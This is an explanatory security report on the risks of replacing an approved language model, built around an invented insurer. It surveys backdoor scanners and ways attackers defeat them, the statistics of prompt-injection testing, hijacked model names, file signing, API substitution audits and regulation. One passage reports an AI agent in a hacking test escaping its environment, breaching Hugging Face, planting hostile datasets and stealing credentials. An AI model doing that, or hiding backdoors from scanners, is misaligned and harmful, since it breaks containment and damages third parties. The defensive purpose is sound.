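- An incomplete trigger often works too, and in some models a single token is enough.

The scanner first gets the model to repeat memorised text, then picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by how strongly the model reacts to each. Because of the third sign, the scanner only needs to find part of the trigger, which is much easier than searching all six billion billion sequences. Khilar reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives.

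That is impressive for a method that assumes so little, but the scanner missed some models, and a clean scan therefore doesn't rule out a backdoor. Microsoft tested it on models of up to 14 billion weights. It can't examine a hosted model because it needs the model's files. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so a backdoor that made the insurer's assistant approve refunds in varied, natural language would be harder to find. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

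The method also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found only weak signs of such memorisation in a backdoor trained for the study. The paper instead trains a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns everything except the hidden behaviour. The paper then compares the two models on a wider range of prompts to find the subjects on which they differ most.

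They tried this on eight backdoored models, with 518 groups of test prompts. On a scale where 1 means the method ranked the groups most closely related to the backdoor at the top, it scored between 0.40 and 0.91, compared with about 0.17 to 0.31 for random rankings. The method identifies a suspicious subject, not the exact trigger, so a person still has to investigate. The researchers had manually added a few groups close to the triggers, because they expected any large collection of prompts to contain some. A tester whose collection had none would probably get worse results.

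Khilar found a way to search for a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's to see what fine-tuning changed, and compares the result with at least five clean fine-tuned copies of the original. It then ranks every token by how unusual its change is. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger.

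All 14 were in very small models, and Khilar also showed how an attacker could defeat the method. One attack kept the backdoor training out of the layers that the method reads and filled those layers with other changes, and the method then succeeded in 0 of 16 cases. Another trained the model to keep its suspicion score low, and the method failed every time, while the backdoor still worked perfectly. Khilar also cites proofs that suggest no scanner will ever find every backdoor. They show that, for some kinds of neural network and under standard assumptions in cryptography, someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient test can find.

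Model B would be hard to check with a method like Khilar's. The insurer could compare it with model A, but compression changes nearly all the weights slightly, and those changes could hide the ones that matter. The insurer could avoid this problem by compressing model A itself. It would still need to test the compressed model's refusals, but it wouldn't have to trust training done by a stranger.

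### What 200 clean tests can prove

Most of a re-review's evidence about behaviour comes from repeated trials, which can miss failures by chance. If testers plant 200 hostile instructions in sample invoices and model A obeys none of them, its true failure rate could still be above zero.

If the model obeys a planted instruction with probability p, the chance that it resists one is 1 − p, and the chance that it resists n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

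(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound on the failure rate the rule of three.

If a model never fails in 200 trials, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/200, or 1.5%. A model with a true failure rate of 1.5% would produce a clean result only about 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 12% would almost never do so. But a model with a rate of 0.5% would produce one 37% of the time, so 200 clean trials can't distinguish it from a model that never fails. Thirty clean trials exclude only rates above about 10%, and it takes 1,000 to lower the bound to 0.3%. A single failure in 200 trials would raise the bound to about 2.4%.

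The calculation assumes the trials are independent. Two hundred rewordings of the same trick are closer to one trial than to 200, because a model that resists the trick once will probably resist it again. The calculation also assumes the test attacks resemble those the application will face. That assumption fails when an attacker develops new attacks for the model, as the jump from 11% to 81% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed.

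Testing on ordinary inputs can't rule out a backdoor. Suppose model B approves any refund when an invoice contains a certain phrase, and none of the 200 test invoices contains it. The tests won't reveal the backdoor, whether it works 1% of the time or every time. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because the bound they put on the failure rate applies only to the kind of input the testers tried. The phrase may be extremely rare in ordinary invoices, but the person who planted the backdoor can write it on every invoice they submit.

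### What a higher rate would cost the insurer

The following numbers are invented. Suppose claimants and fraudsters send the insurer 50 invoices a month containing planted instructions to issue a refund. Model A passed all 200 trials, so its failure rate is probably no higher than 1.5%. At that rate, an average of 0.75 instructions would succeed each month, or nine a year.

The department then switches to model B without another review. If someone had run the same 200 trials on model B, it would have obeyed 24 of the instructions, or 12%. At that rate, six instructions succeed in an average month, or 72 a year. An estimate from 200 trials is fairly rough, and the true rate could be from about 8% to 17%, or four to nine successes a month.

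| | Model A, at its upper bound | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of obeying planted instructions | 1.5% | 12% |
| Expected successes in a month | 0.75 | 6 |
| Chance of at least one success in a month | 53% | 99.8% |
| Expected monthly loss with a $100 cap | $75 | $600 |

The last row assumes that the payment system enforces a $100 cap on each refund. In that case, even model B costs the insurer only about $7,200 a year, possibly less than it saves on hardware, and the department could reasonably argue for keeping it. If the cap is only a sentence in the system prompt, each success could cost far more than $100, and the difference between 0.75 and six successes a month becomes much more serious.

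If model B also had a backdoor as reliable as the ones in the BackReveal experiment, at least 94% of invoices with the trigger would succeed. An attacker who sent 50 of them could expect about 47 refunds, and the 200 trials would not have revealed the backdoor. The cap would still limit the loss to about $4,700.

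## Proving which model is running

The insurer's 200 clean trials are evidence about the claims assistant only while model A is answering, so the insurer needs a way to confirm that it is. With a downloaded model, the insurer can do this easily and with near certainty by comparing the files it holds with the ones it approved. With a hosted model, it has to trust the supplier or look for signs of a change in the answers.

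### Why a name is weak evidence

The easiest check is to read the model's name in the settings file. On Hugging Face, this combines the publisher's account name and the model's own name, as in "AIOrg/Translator_v1". Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that such a name can end up pointing to a stranger's files. When an organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the account name again, upload a different model under the old name and wait for applications to download it.

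After a simple deletion, downloads fail until someone registers the name again, so a developer may notice. The danger is harder to see when a company moves its models to a new account, for example after a takeover, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. If the company then deletes the old account and an attacker registers it, the redirect stops and applications that use the old name download the attacker's model without any interruption.

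Unit 42 tried this on two cloud platforms. In Google's Vertex AI, it found models that Google still listed as verified although their original accounts no longer existed. The team registered one of the abandoned names, uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell, and gained access to the isolated environment where Vertex AI ran the model. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. The team also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim.

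These were demonstrations, and the researchers removed their hostile code afterwards. Since Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned daily for abandoned models and blocked their deployment. That helps customers of Vertex AI, but not an insurer whose server downloads models from the hub by name.

An attacker who can't take over a name can choose one that looks legitimate. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, summarises a report by the security company Pluto Security on 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts. The campaign began in September 2026 and was separate from the fake Qwen2 model that appeared in March that year. The attacker presented the repositories as small test versions of Qwen2, an Alibaba model, to attract people who run models on servers with powerful graphics chips.

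The most popular repository, "MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny", had 28,412 downloads by 28 October. Instead of a model, it contained a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner if the user had turned on "trust_remote_code". Hugging Face's scanners didn't flag it, and 19 more repositories appeared within days of the first removals. Pluto Security warns that the number of downloads isn't the number of infected servers, and it estimates that the attacker's main wallet received only about $5,000. But some versions also opened a reverse shell, which could do an insurer far more damage than a miner.

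A model's description is also weak evidence of which model is running. The fake privacy filter that HiddenLayer found in May copied the description of OpenAI's real one almost word for word.

### Hashes, a manifest and an approved list

A hash depends on a file's contents, so renaming the file doesn't change it. An organisation that runs its own models can build a check on this in five steps:

1. Hash every artefact in the approved download, including the tokenizer, settings file, chat template and any Python code. The usual method, SHA-256, produces a string of 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same string.
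2. List the files and their hashes in a manifest, which is a short text file. Add the runtime's version and settings and a hash of the system prompt, because the review covered those too.
3. Sign the manifest with a digital key that only the security team can use. Without a signature, anyone able to replace a file could also replace its hash in the manifest.
4. Store the files and the signed manifest in the internal model registry, where the business unit can read them but not change them.
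5. Configure the deployment system, the software that installs new versions of an application on the servers, to verify the signature and hash the files again. It should stop if anything differs, or if the manifest isn't on the security team's approved list for that particular application.

Suppose the claims department edits its settings file to request model B. The only approved manifest for the claims assistant doesn't include model B's file, so the deployment system cancels the release. Model A keeps running, and the developer receives an error message that explains how to request a review. The table shows the results of some other changes.

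| What the department tries to install | Name matches? | Hashes match? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, unchanged | Yes | Yes | Installed |
| Model B under its own name | No | No | Refused |
| Model B, renamed as model A | Yes | No | Refused |
| Model A with an edited chat template | Yes | All but one | Refused |
| Model A with stronger compression of its working memory | Yes | Yes | Installed, unless the manifest also covers runtime settings |

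The check works only if nobody can bypass it. A developer who can log in to the server might copy in a new file after the release, so the runtime should repeat the check each time it loads a model. Hashing a 16-gigabyte file usually takes less than a minute. A check on local files also can't detect when a gateway redirects requests to another service, so the gateway needs its own approved list. If the security team hasn't approved a fallback model in advance, the check will keep the application offline when the main model fails.

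The approved list also needs an owner outside the business unit. If the developer who edits the settings file can add model B to the list too, they can get past the check by editing one more line.

### Pinning a download to one revision

An organisation that still downloads models from a hub can at least pin the download to the approved revision. Hugging Face keeps each model in a Git repository, which records every revision and gives it an identifier computed from its contents and history. Hugging Face's software fetches the latest revision by default. Unit 42 recommends adding the approved revision's identifier to the request.

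Düzgün found that the Mir2k account made its chat template malicious after upload. A server pinned to the earlier revision would not have received that change. Pinning also protects against an attacker who re-registers a name. The attacker's repository wouldn't contain the pinned revision, so the download would fail instead of fetching its files.

Developers can make mistakes when pinning a model's version. Pinning to "main", for example, does not fix the version, because that label moves to each new revision. Some models also load their Python code from a second repository. Transformers has a separate setting for pinning that code, so a developer could pin the weights and leave the code free to change.

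Publishers can delete pinned files, which is another reason to keep a copy in the internal registry. Unit 42 also advises searching the organisation's code for every reference to a model, including those in default values, examples and comments, which developers tend to forget.

### What a signature proves

The signer uses a private key to compute a digital signature from the manifest, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact manifest. If the files' hashes also match those in the manifest, the files are the ones that person signed.

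The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model signing tool in April 2025. It hashes all the files in a model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest, signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file. The signer can use an ordinary key or Sigstore, a free service that ties a signature to an email account or an automated build system and records it in a public log. With Sigstore, the signer doesn't have to protect a private key for years.

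NVIDIA began signing the models in its own catalogue with this format in 2025, but most models on Hugging Face then had no such signature, so a business unit can expect many models it can't verify this way. ETSI's standard calls for developers to publish hashes, which is easier, but a hash on the download page is weak protection if an attacker who controls the account can change both the model and the hash.

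A valid signature shows who signed a model's files and that they haven't changed since, but it doesn't show that the model is safe. Mir2k could have signed its files with the trojan inside, and every signature check would have succeeded. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data would also produce a valid signature. The insurer's own signature instead records that the security team examined and accepted these files, so it is only as reliable as that examination.

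### Inventories of model components

Manifests specify what the deployment system may run. A security team also needs to be able to find every application that uses a given model. For example, when Cornelißen reported that Ollama still offered a malicious model, an organisation with a hundred applications would have needed to find out quickly whether any of them contained it.

A team can answer that with an AI bill of materials that software can read. Two widely used formats for listing software components now cover models. OWASP's CycloneDX added them in 2023, and the Linux Foundation's SPDX added them in 2024. For example, the insurer's entry for model B could show that model B derives from model A, so if someone found a flaw in model A, the team would know to check both.

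Publishers can leave the hash and lineage fields in these formats empty, and as of 2025 few models on public hubs came with a complete inventory, so an organisation will usually have to produce its own. It should generate the inventory from the files the deployment system has just hashed, because a hand-written one can become as outdated as the approval.

### The 2026 breach of Hugging Face

Someone who breaks into the hub can also change files without changing their name or the account that hosts them. In July 2026, an AI agent got into Hugging Face's production systems. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later timeline, which traces the agent to an OpenAI test of hacking ability. The agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the test's solutions. It planted hostile datasets that ran code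 on the machines processing them, then collected credentials and moved through the internal network.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the site). The company also checked its published software packages and container images (ready-made bundles of software) and found them clean. According to the later timeline, the only customer content accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to the test, and the intrusion affected no other public models, datasets, Spaces or packages.

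Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the five datasets are the customer content Hugging Face identified, not the full extent of the intrusion. The agent was active in the company's infrastructure for about two and a half days and, according to the timeline, moved into the source-control systems, where developers keep their code.

On this evidence, the breach probably altered no model files. The agent was looking for test answers, and investigators reconstructed about 17,600 of its actions. But the finding of "no evidence of tampering" relies on investigators having found everything the agent did. An organisation that recorded a model's hashes before 9 July, when the recovered activity began, could download the same revision again and compare the hashes. An organisation with no hashes or copy from before that date would have to rely on Hugging Face's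 investigation.

### What a supplier can show about a hosted model

If the insurer moved to a hosted model, it would have no files to hash. It could pin a dated or numbered version name, where the supplier offers one, and log the model name that many services return with each answer. These records would show a changed setting or a declared fallback to another model. But they still rely on the supplier's word, and a dishonest reseller can return any name.

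A contract can require the supplier to keep a version unchanged and to give notice of updates, including updates to compression or hidden system prompts. This gives the customer a remedy if the supplier breaks the agreement, but no way to detect the breach.

Some hardware can provide technical evidence of what it is running, known as attestation. A protected chip hashes the software it loads and signs the result with a key from its manufacturer, and the customer compares that hash with an expected value. If the software also hashes the weights, a supplier could prove that it was running the same ones as last month without revealing them. The customer would still need an independent reason to trust the software and an expected value from the day of the review. Few large suppliers offered this for their main models in 2025, so most customers have to examine the model's answers instead.

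The risk of deception is greatest with resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared official APIs with three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to sell access to models such as GPT-5. The shadow APIs often behaved differently from the official ones, and some of their endpoints (the addresses to which an application sends requests) gave answers consistent with a falsely named model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that a provider may also substitute a model unintentionally. The replacement might be a smaller model from the same family, a fine-tuned variant or a model from another family.

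### Testing a model through its answers

Two copies of the same model rarely give identical answers to the same prompt, because most services choose words partly at random. A test therefore has to compare patterns over many answers. It also has to allow for legitimate differences in settings, such as temperature, which can change those patterns even when the model is the same.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for occasional answers that the named model would be unlikely to write. The tester needs a trusted copy of that model, so the method suits open-weight models. The tester sends ordinary prompts to the service, then uses the trusted copy to calculate how improbable each word of the answers is. An improbable word has a high "surprisal". Each answer gets a score:

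z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

If the named model's answer would typically total 60, with a standard deviation of 8, an answer that totals 84 scores (84 − 60) / 8 = 3. The method first finds the temperature at which the scores average closest to zero, so that an unusual temperature isn't mistaken for a different model. It then counts the answers that score above 3 and compares the count with a limit based on 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. In the tests, the limit was between five and eight such answers out of 200.

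The researchers simulated a provider that secretly sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model. The table shows how often 200 requests were enough to detect the substitution when the named model was Qwen3.8-27B.

| Secret substitute | Short answers | Longer answers, default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| The same release, from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
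| Related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Smaller relative, Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Different family, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

With Gemma-4-31B-it as the named model, the test detected every substitute at least 89% of the time. Each audit costs under $0.16 in fees and takes a few minutes on a graphics chip. But the test did worst at detecting a model's previous release, the substitute a business customer might most plausibly receive after a rollback. When that release ran on its developer's platform and wrote longer answers, the test detected it at most 7% of the time, even when it answered a quarter of the requests.

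False alarms were rare, with a highest rate of 6.9% across the 26 real endpoints that the researchers classified as honest. They analysed some endpoints separately, including one that openly adds its own system prompt. The test flagged that endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. It may well run the named model, but a security team would want the alarm because an added prompt changes the approved configuration. Endpoints that compressed the model to 4 bits passed the test on short answers. Compression can weaken refusals, so a customer who cares about them can't treat a pass as proof that nothing relevant has changed.

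Two older tests detected none of the 10% substitutions in the same short-answer experiments. Mei and colleagues adapted both tests and set their limits to allow for many legitimate configurations, so the result doesn't show that the tests fail in every setting. One of the tests comes from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which also recommends ordinary prompts, because a dishonest provider that recognises a special test question can send it to the real model and keep using the substitute for everyone else.

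### Testing without the weights

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for models whose weights are secret. The test compares a reseller with a trusted endpoint, such as the developer's own service, by repeatedly asking both to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models choose some options more often than others, and these preferences differ between models, so the frequencies of the choices can help identify which model is running.

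For each question, a statistical test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the endpoints behave identically. The method then combines the p-values so that the smallest has the most influence, which means one question can be enough to detect a difference. For example, if five questions are weighted equally and four give p-values of 0.5 while the fifth gives 0.001, the combined p-value is about 0.005, well below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

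Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, each disguised as every other, which makes 240 pairs. They report high detection rates with five questions and 250 requests per audit, at an estimated cost of $0.003 to $0.048. Those rates apply when the reseller replaces the model for every request. The method tests behaviour, not weights, and some models failed the audit after a minor change in settings, even though the right model was still running. Questions like "choose a colour" also seem fairly easy for a dishonest reseller to recognise.

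A customer who buys directly from the developer has no second endpoint to compare with, but can compare the service's current outputs with its earlier ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) did this for 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months. Every hour, the researchers requested a single token and the probabilities the model gave to possible tokens, then looked for shifts in those probabilities. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, about 15% of the total. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same.

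Most of these changes remain unexplained. The researchers asked some of the providers about them. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. A new runtime or different hardware can also shift the probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) develops a cheaper way for customers who can't see the model's internals to detect such shifts, and tests it on fine-tuned and trimmed models as well as live services. This method also detects only whether something has changed, not what caused it.

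For a hosted model, the security team could record the model's answers to a set of questions as a fingerprint on the day of the review, then ask the same questions every week. At a 5% false alarm rate, the team should expect two or three false alarms a year, so after an alarm it should run the test again and ask the supplier about the difference before accusing the supplier of fraud. If the difference persists, the team can repeat the injection and refusal tests without waiting for an explanation.

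A fingerprint test can also miss a second model that answers only certain requests. Claude Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, but a request to choose a colour would not have triggered the handover. The weekly questions should therefore include some that resemble the application's real work, such as summarising a medical claim.

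## What standards and regulators require when a model is replaced

Once the insurer knows that model B has replaced model A, someone has to decide whether to repeat the review. Outside rules rarely determine the answer. As of December 2026, most standards and guidance on model changes are voluntary. The EU's AI Act will be binding for some replacements, but its rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027.

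The table below compares ETSI's European standard, the AI Act and three US texts. One of the US texts is a requirement from HITRUST, an organisation whose framework companies use to have their information security assessed. The other two come from government bodies: NIST's unfinished *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, and the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve wrote with two other banking regulators.

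| Text | Does it cover a model swap? | Who has to act? | What do they repeat? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI's standard | Yes | Whoever builds or runs the system | Evaluations of the model | Only if a contract, regulator or company policy adopts it |
| HITRUST's requirement (draft wording) | Yes, explicitly | The organisation under assessment | Documentation, tests and approval | Only for assessments that include AI security |
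| NIST's overlays | Not yet | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | No |
| US banking guidance | Not for generative or agentic AI | Mainly large banks | Validation, depending on the change | No |
| EU AI Act | Some swaps in high-risk systems | The system's provider, or a user who becomes one | The conformity assessment | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |

### "Shall" and "should" in ETSI's standard

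ETSI adopted the standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. An organisation that ignores a "shall" can't properly claim to meet the standard, while one that departs from a "should" still can. (ETSI doesn't allow "must" in its documents, except in quotations.)

Provision 5.2.3-3 requires developers and system operators to "re-run evaluations" on any released model they plan to use, however small the change. A stranger released model B and the claims department plans to use it, so an insurer that follows the standard has to evaluate it, even though it is a compressed copy of a model that already passed.

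In Provision 5.4.1-2, ETSI recommends that developers treat "major AI system updates" as new versions of a model and carry out new security testing, but it doesn't define "major". A move to another developer's model surely qualifies, but a minor release or a compressed copy may not. The supplier's version number is a poor guide, because compression can weaken a model's refusals without changing its version. An organisation that adopts the standard has to write its own definition, and a business unit in a hurry has a reason to prefer a narrow one because it would require less testing.

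The recommendation is weaker than the requirement but more specific, because it names security testing while the requirement mentions only "evaluations". The insurer could argue that it had met the requirement by measuring how accurately model B summarises claims, without testing whether it follows hostile instructions planted in an invoice.

Other provisions close part of this gap. Provision 5.1.3-1.1, also a requirement, calls for threat modelling and risk management whenever someone adds or updates a setting or configuration option. On a plain reading, that includes the claims department's one-line edit. The table shows how several other provisions would apply to the switch.

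| Provision | Force | What the insurer would do |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2.3-2 and its sub-provisions | Shall | If model B is poorly documented or secured, justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add controls and share the document with claims staff |
| 5.2.3-4 | Shall | Tell claims staff before the model changes |
| 5.2.4-3 | Should | Keep a log of changes to the system prompt and model configuration |
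| 5.2.5-2.1 | Should | Use independent security testers |
| 5.2.1-3.1 | Should | Be able to go back to a known good state, such as the approved configuration with model A |

ETSI defines a developer as anyone who creates or adapts a model or an AI system, and a system operator as anyone responsible for deploying or maintaining one. The insurer built its own assistant, so it is probably both. A company that bought a finished assistant would usually be only an operator. It would still have to re-run evaluations, but the recommendation on major updates would apply to its vendor. ETSI assigns these duties to organisations, so the insurer has to decide whether the claims department or the security team runs the tests.

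The requirement does little to help when a supplier changes a hosted model without telling customers, because a customer can't evaluate a model it doesn't know it is about to use. For this case, ETSI recommends, but does not require, that developers give operators previews and versioned access, and that both monitor the system for changes in behaviour that could affect security.

National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. Adoption gives the standard official standing in their countries but doesn't oblige companies to follow it. WiredGov reported in January 2026 that the UK would soon update its code of practice on AI security to match. ETSI was then still developing its method for assessing whether an organisation meets the standard.

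### ETSI's examples of what to repeat

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives non-binding examples of how four imaginary organisations might meet each provision. ETSI wrote the guide for the standard's predecessor, but the wording of the two main provisions hasn't changed.

One organisation runs a chatbot on another company's language model. When it switches to a new major version, it uses automated tests to check that the guardrails still work. This check is easy to overlook because the filters themselves haven't changed. For any major update, the guide recommends a security assessment that includes attacks by testers on both the system and the model.

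In a case similar to the insurer's, an organisation that sells fraud detection software finds a model on a public hub that raises fewer false alarms than any other, but the model has no documentation and its developer can't supply more details. The organisation records why it wants the model and how the model compares with the alternatives. It then scans the files for serialization attacks, such as code hidden in a pickle file, and tests the model with hostile inputs. At first it uses the model only on low-risk cases, with closer monitoring.

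These steps would suit model B too, but scanning only for serialization attacks would not be enough. Model B is a GGUF file, so the insurer also needs to check its chat template and look for data after the weights.

Other examples are less demanding. The chatbot's owner may either run its own tests or "consult external evaluations" to meet the requirement to re-run evaluations. The second option is hard to reconcile with "re-run", and it could leave the main risk untested. Published evaluations don't always include hijacking tests, and no outside evaluator will have used the insurer's own prompts and refund service.

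The guide also suggests giving users at least a month's notice of a new model and at least a month to try it. Some suppliers give too little notice to make that possible. For example, a business unit that relies on one of Google's "latest" model names may get only two weeks' notice.

ETSI (2026) has since published a separate specification, TS 104 008, for checking compliance automatically and continuously. ETSI's stated reason is that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for AI systems that keep changing. The same reasoning could apply to a one-time security review.

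### HITRUST's requirement

HITRUST's draft wording is clearer that replacing a model counts as a change, because it covers both upgrades to a new version and "moving to completely different models". The organisation has to document, test and approve each change before deployment. When it upgrades an outside developer's model, it also has to obtain and review the release notes. The draft requirement applies wherever the model came from and however the system is built.

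An assessor can check this by sampling model changes and asking for the testing and approval records. HITRUST also suggests measuring the percentage of an organisation's models that changed without documentation. That figure would be useful to any security team that suspects drift after approval, even if it doesn't want an assessment. The requirement may not apply if the organisation deployed no new models or versions in the past 12 months.

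Its weak point is that it relies on the organisation's own software change control policy. If the insurer's policy treats a new model name as a routine edit that one colleague can approve, the claims department could comply without involving the security team. It also calls for testing without specifying security testing. Release notes may not make up for this, because suppliers write few updates mainly for security, and the stranger who posted model B may not have published any notes.

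HITRUST adds the requirement to every assessment that includes its AI security option. Assessment is voluntary, although a customer may insist on it. An organisation preparing for an assessment should check the draft wording against the current text of the requirement, numbered 06.09bAISecSystem.1.

### US government guidance

HITRUST links its requirement to passages in two earlier US government publications, both of which are advice rather than regulation. *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which the cybersecurity agency CISA issued in November 2023, includes advice on a "secure by design approach to updates". *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the National Security Agency (NSA) issued in April 2024, covers validating a system before and during use, and updating it regularly.

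According to WiredGov, ETSI's standard also builds on the 2023 guidelines, so its agreement with HITRUST that a new model needs new tests is less independent than it looks.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing more detailed guidance based on SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls. It plans overlays, which select controls from the catalogue and adapt them to a particular kind of system, for five AI uses, including language model assistants and agents. NIST intends to address components such as model weights and configuration settings.

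On 20 October 2026, NIST changed the name of its project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). An executive order of 29 September had told federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The new name doesn't mean that the overlays now concern more powerful systems. NIST did not change the documents it had already issued, so a search for them needs to include both names.

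So far the project's page lists only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026. The outline covers predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications. The insurer's assistant uses a different kind of model. A security team can't yet cite the overlays as a reason to repeat a review.

### Banking guidance that leaves out generative AI

US banking regulators intend their guidance on models for cases like the replacement risk model that misled JPMorgan in 2012. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance with a shorter text, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates.

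The Federal Reserve and the other agencies expect a bank to validate a model, generally before first use, by evaluating whether it performs as expected and where its limits are. How often and how thoroughly the bank repeats this validation depends on several factors, including the "frequency and scope of model changes". A bank that adjusts one input could therefore do less than one that installs a new model, but the agencies set no threshold for either.

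A bank with an urgent business need may start using a model before validation is complete. It should then tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The same principles apply to a model bought from a vendor, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore applies when a bank replaces a statistical model for scoring loan applicants, but not when it replaces the language model in its customer assistant. Its advice would still be sensible for a bank that lost access to Claude Fable 5 on a Friday evening and needed a substitute by Monday. The agencies expect the bank's general risk management to determine suitable controls for the excluded systems, but they don't specify any.

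The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers. The agencies state that they won't criticise a bank for not complying, though they may act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The exclusion may not last. In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies planned to request information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI. For now, a bank's security team can apply the approach to a language model but can't cite SR 26-2 as its authority.

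### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems with a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. A high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

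Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, examines when a change makes a new assessment necessary. The Act calls such a change a "substantial modification". The definition has two parts:

- The initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the purpose for which it was assessed.

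If both are true, the result legally counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment. However, Schnurr notes that under the EU's general guide to product rules, a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects the modification didn't affect.

Replacing a model isn't automatically a substantial modification. Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking job applicants. The vendor later replaces the underlying model with a newer version, which significantly affects the system's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated such an update, so two vendors could make the same replacement and have different duties. A provider that describes future changes broadly at the start may avoid later assessments if the changes stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

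It is also unclear how much worse a model has to become before compliance is "affected". Schnurr suggests learning from the European Commission's draft guidance on a separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act. The draft's factors include whether an update enables new attack scenarios or changes the likelihood of a known risk. The eightfold increase in successful attacks in the insurer's invented figures would seem to meet that test. But the Cyber Resilience Act has a narrower focus, and Schnurr recommends the draft's method rather than its thresholds.

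Assessing one system at a time can miss how a change affects other systems. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery. Two others use that score, one to advise on anaesthetic doses and one to set the threshold for alarms on the ward. The provider of the scoring system updates its model under a plan declared in advance, so the update probably isn't a substantial modification. Yet the alarm system may perform worse because it now receives scores outside the range its provider tested.

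Schnurr wants the Commission to publish lists of changes that do and don't count, and criteria for judging the rest. The paper comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. Both companies gave support or input to the series, and both would benefit from predictable rules. But the uncertainty the paper describes is real, and as of June 2026 the Commission had not issued its guidelines on the subject.

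### When a user becomes a provider

The Act places most high-risk duties on a system's provider, usually the company that developed it, and fewer on a deployer, which uses it. A company that builds a high-risk system for its own staff is normally both, and is the provider from the start, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. When that company replaces the model, it has to decide whether the change is substantial and, if so, arrange the new assessment.

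A company that buys a high-risk system starts as a deployer, but it can become the provider by replacing the model. Under the wording in activeMind.legal's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it makes a substantial modification and the system remains high-risk. If the vendor of the retailer's ranking system installs a new model, the vendor is responsible for any new assessment. But the retailer becomes the provider if its own staff install the same model and the change is substantial, even if someone in the personnel department only edits one line of settings.

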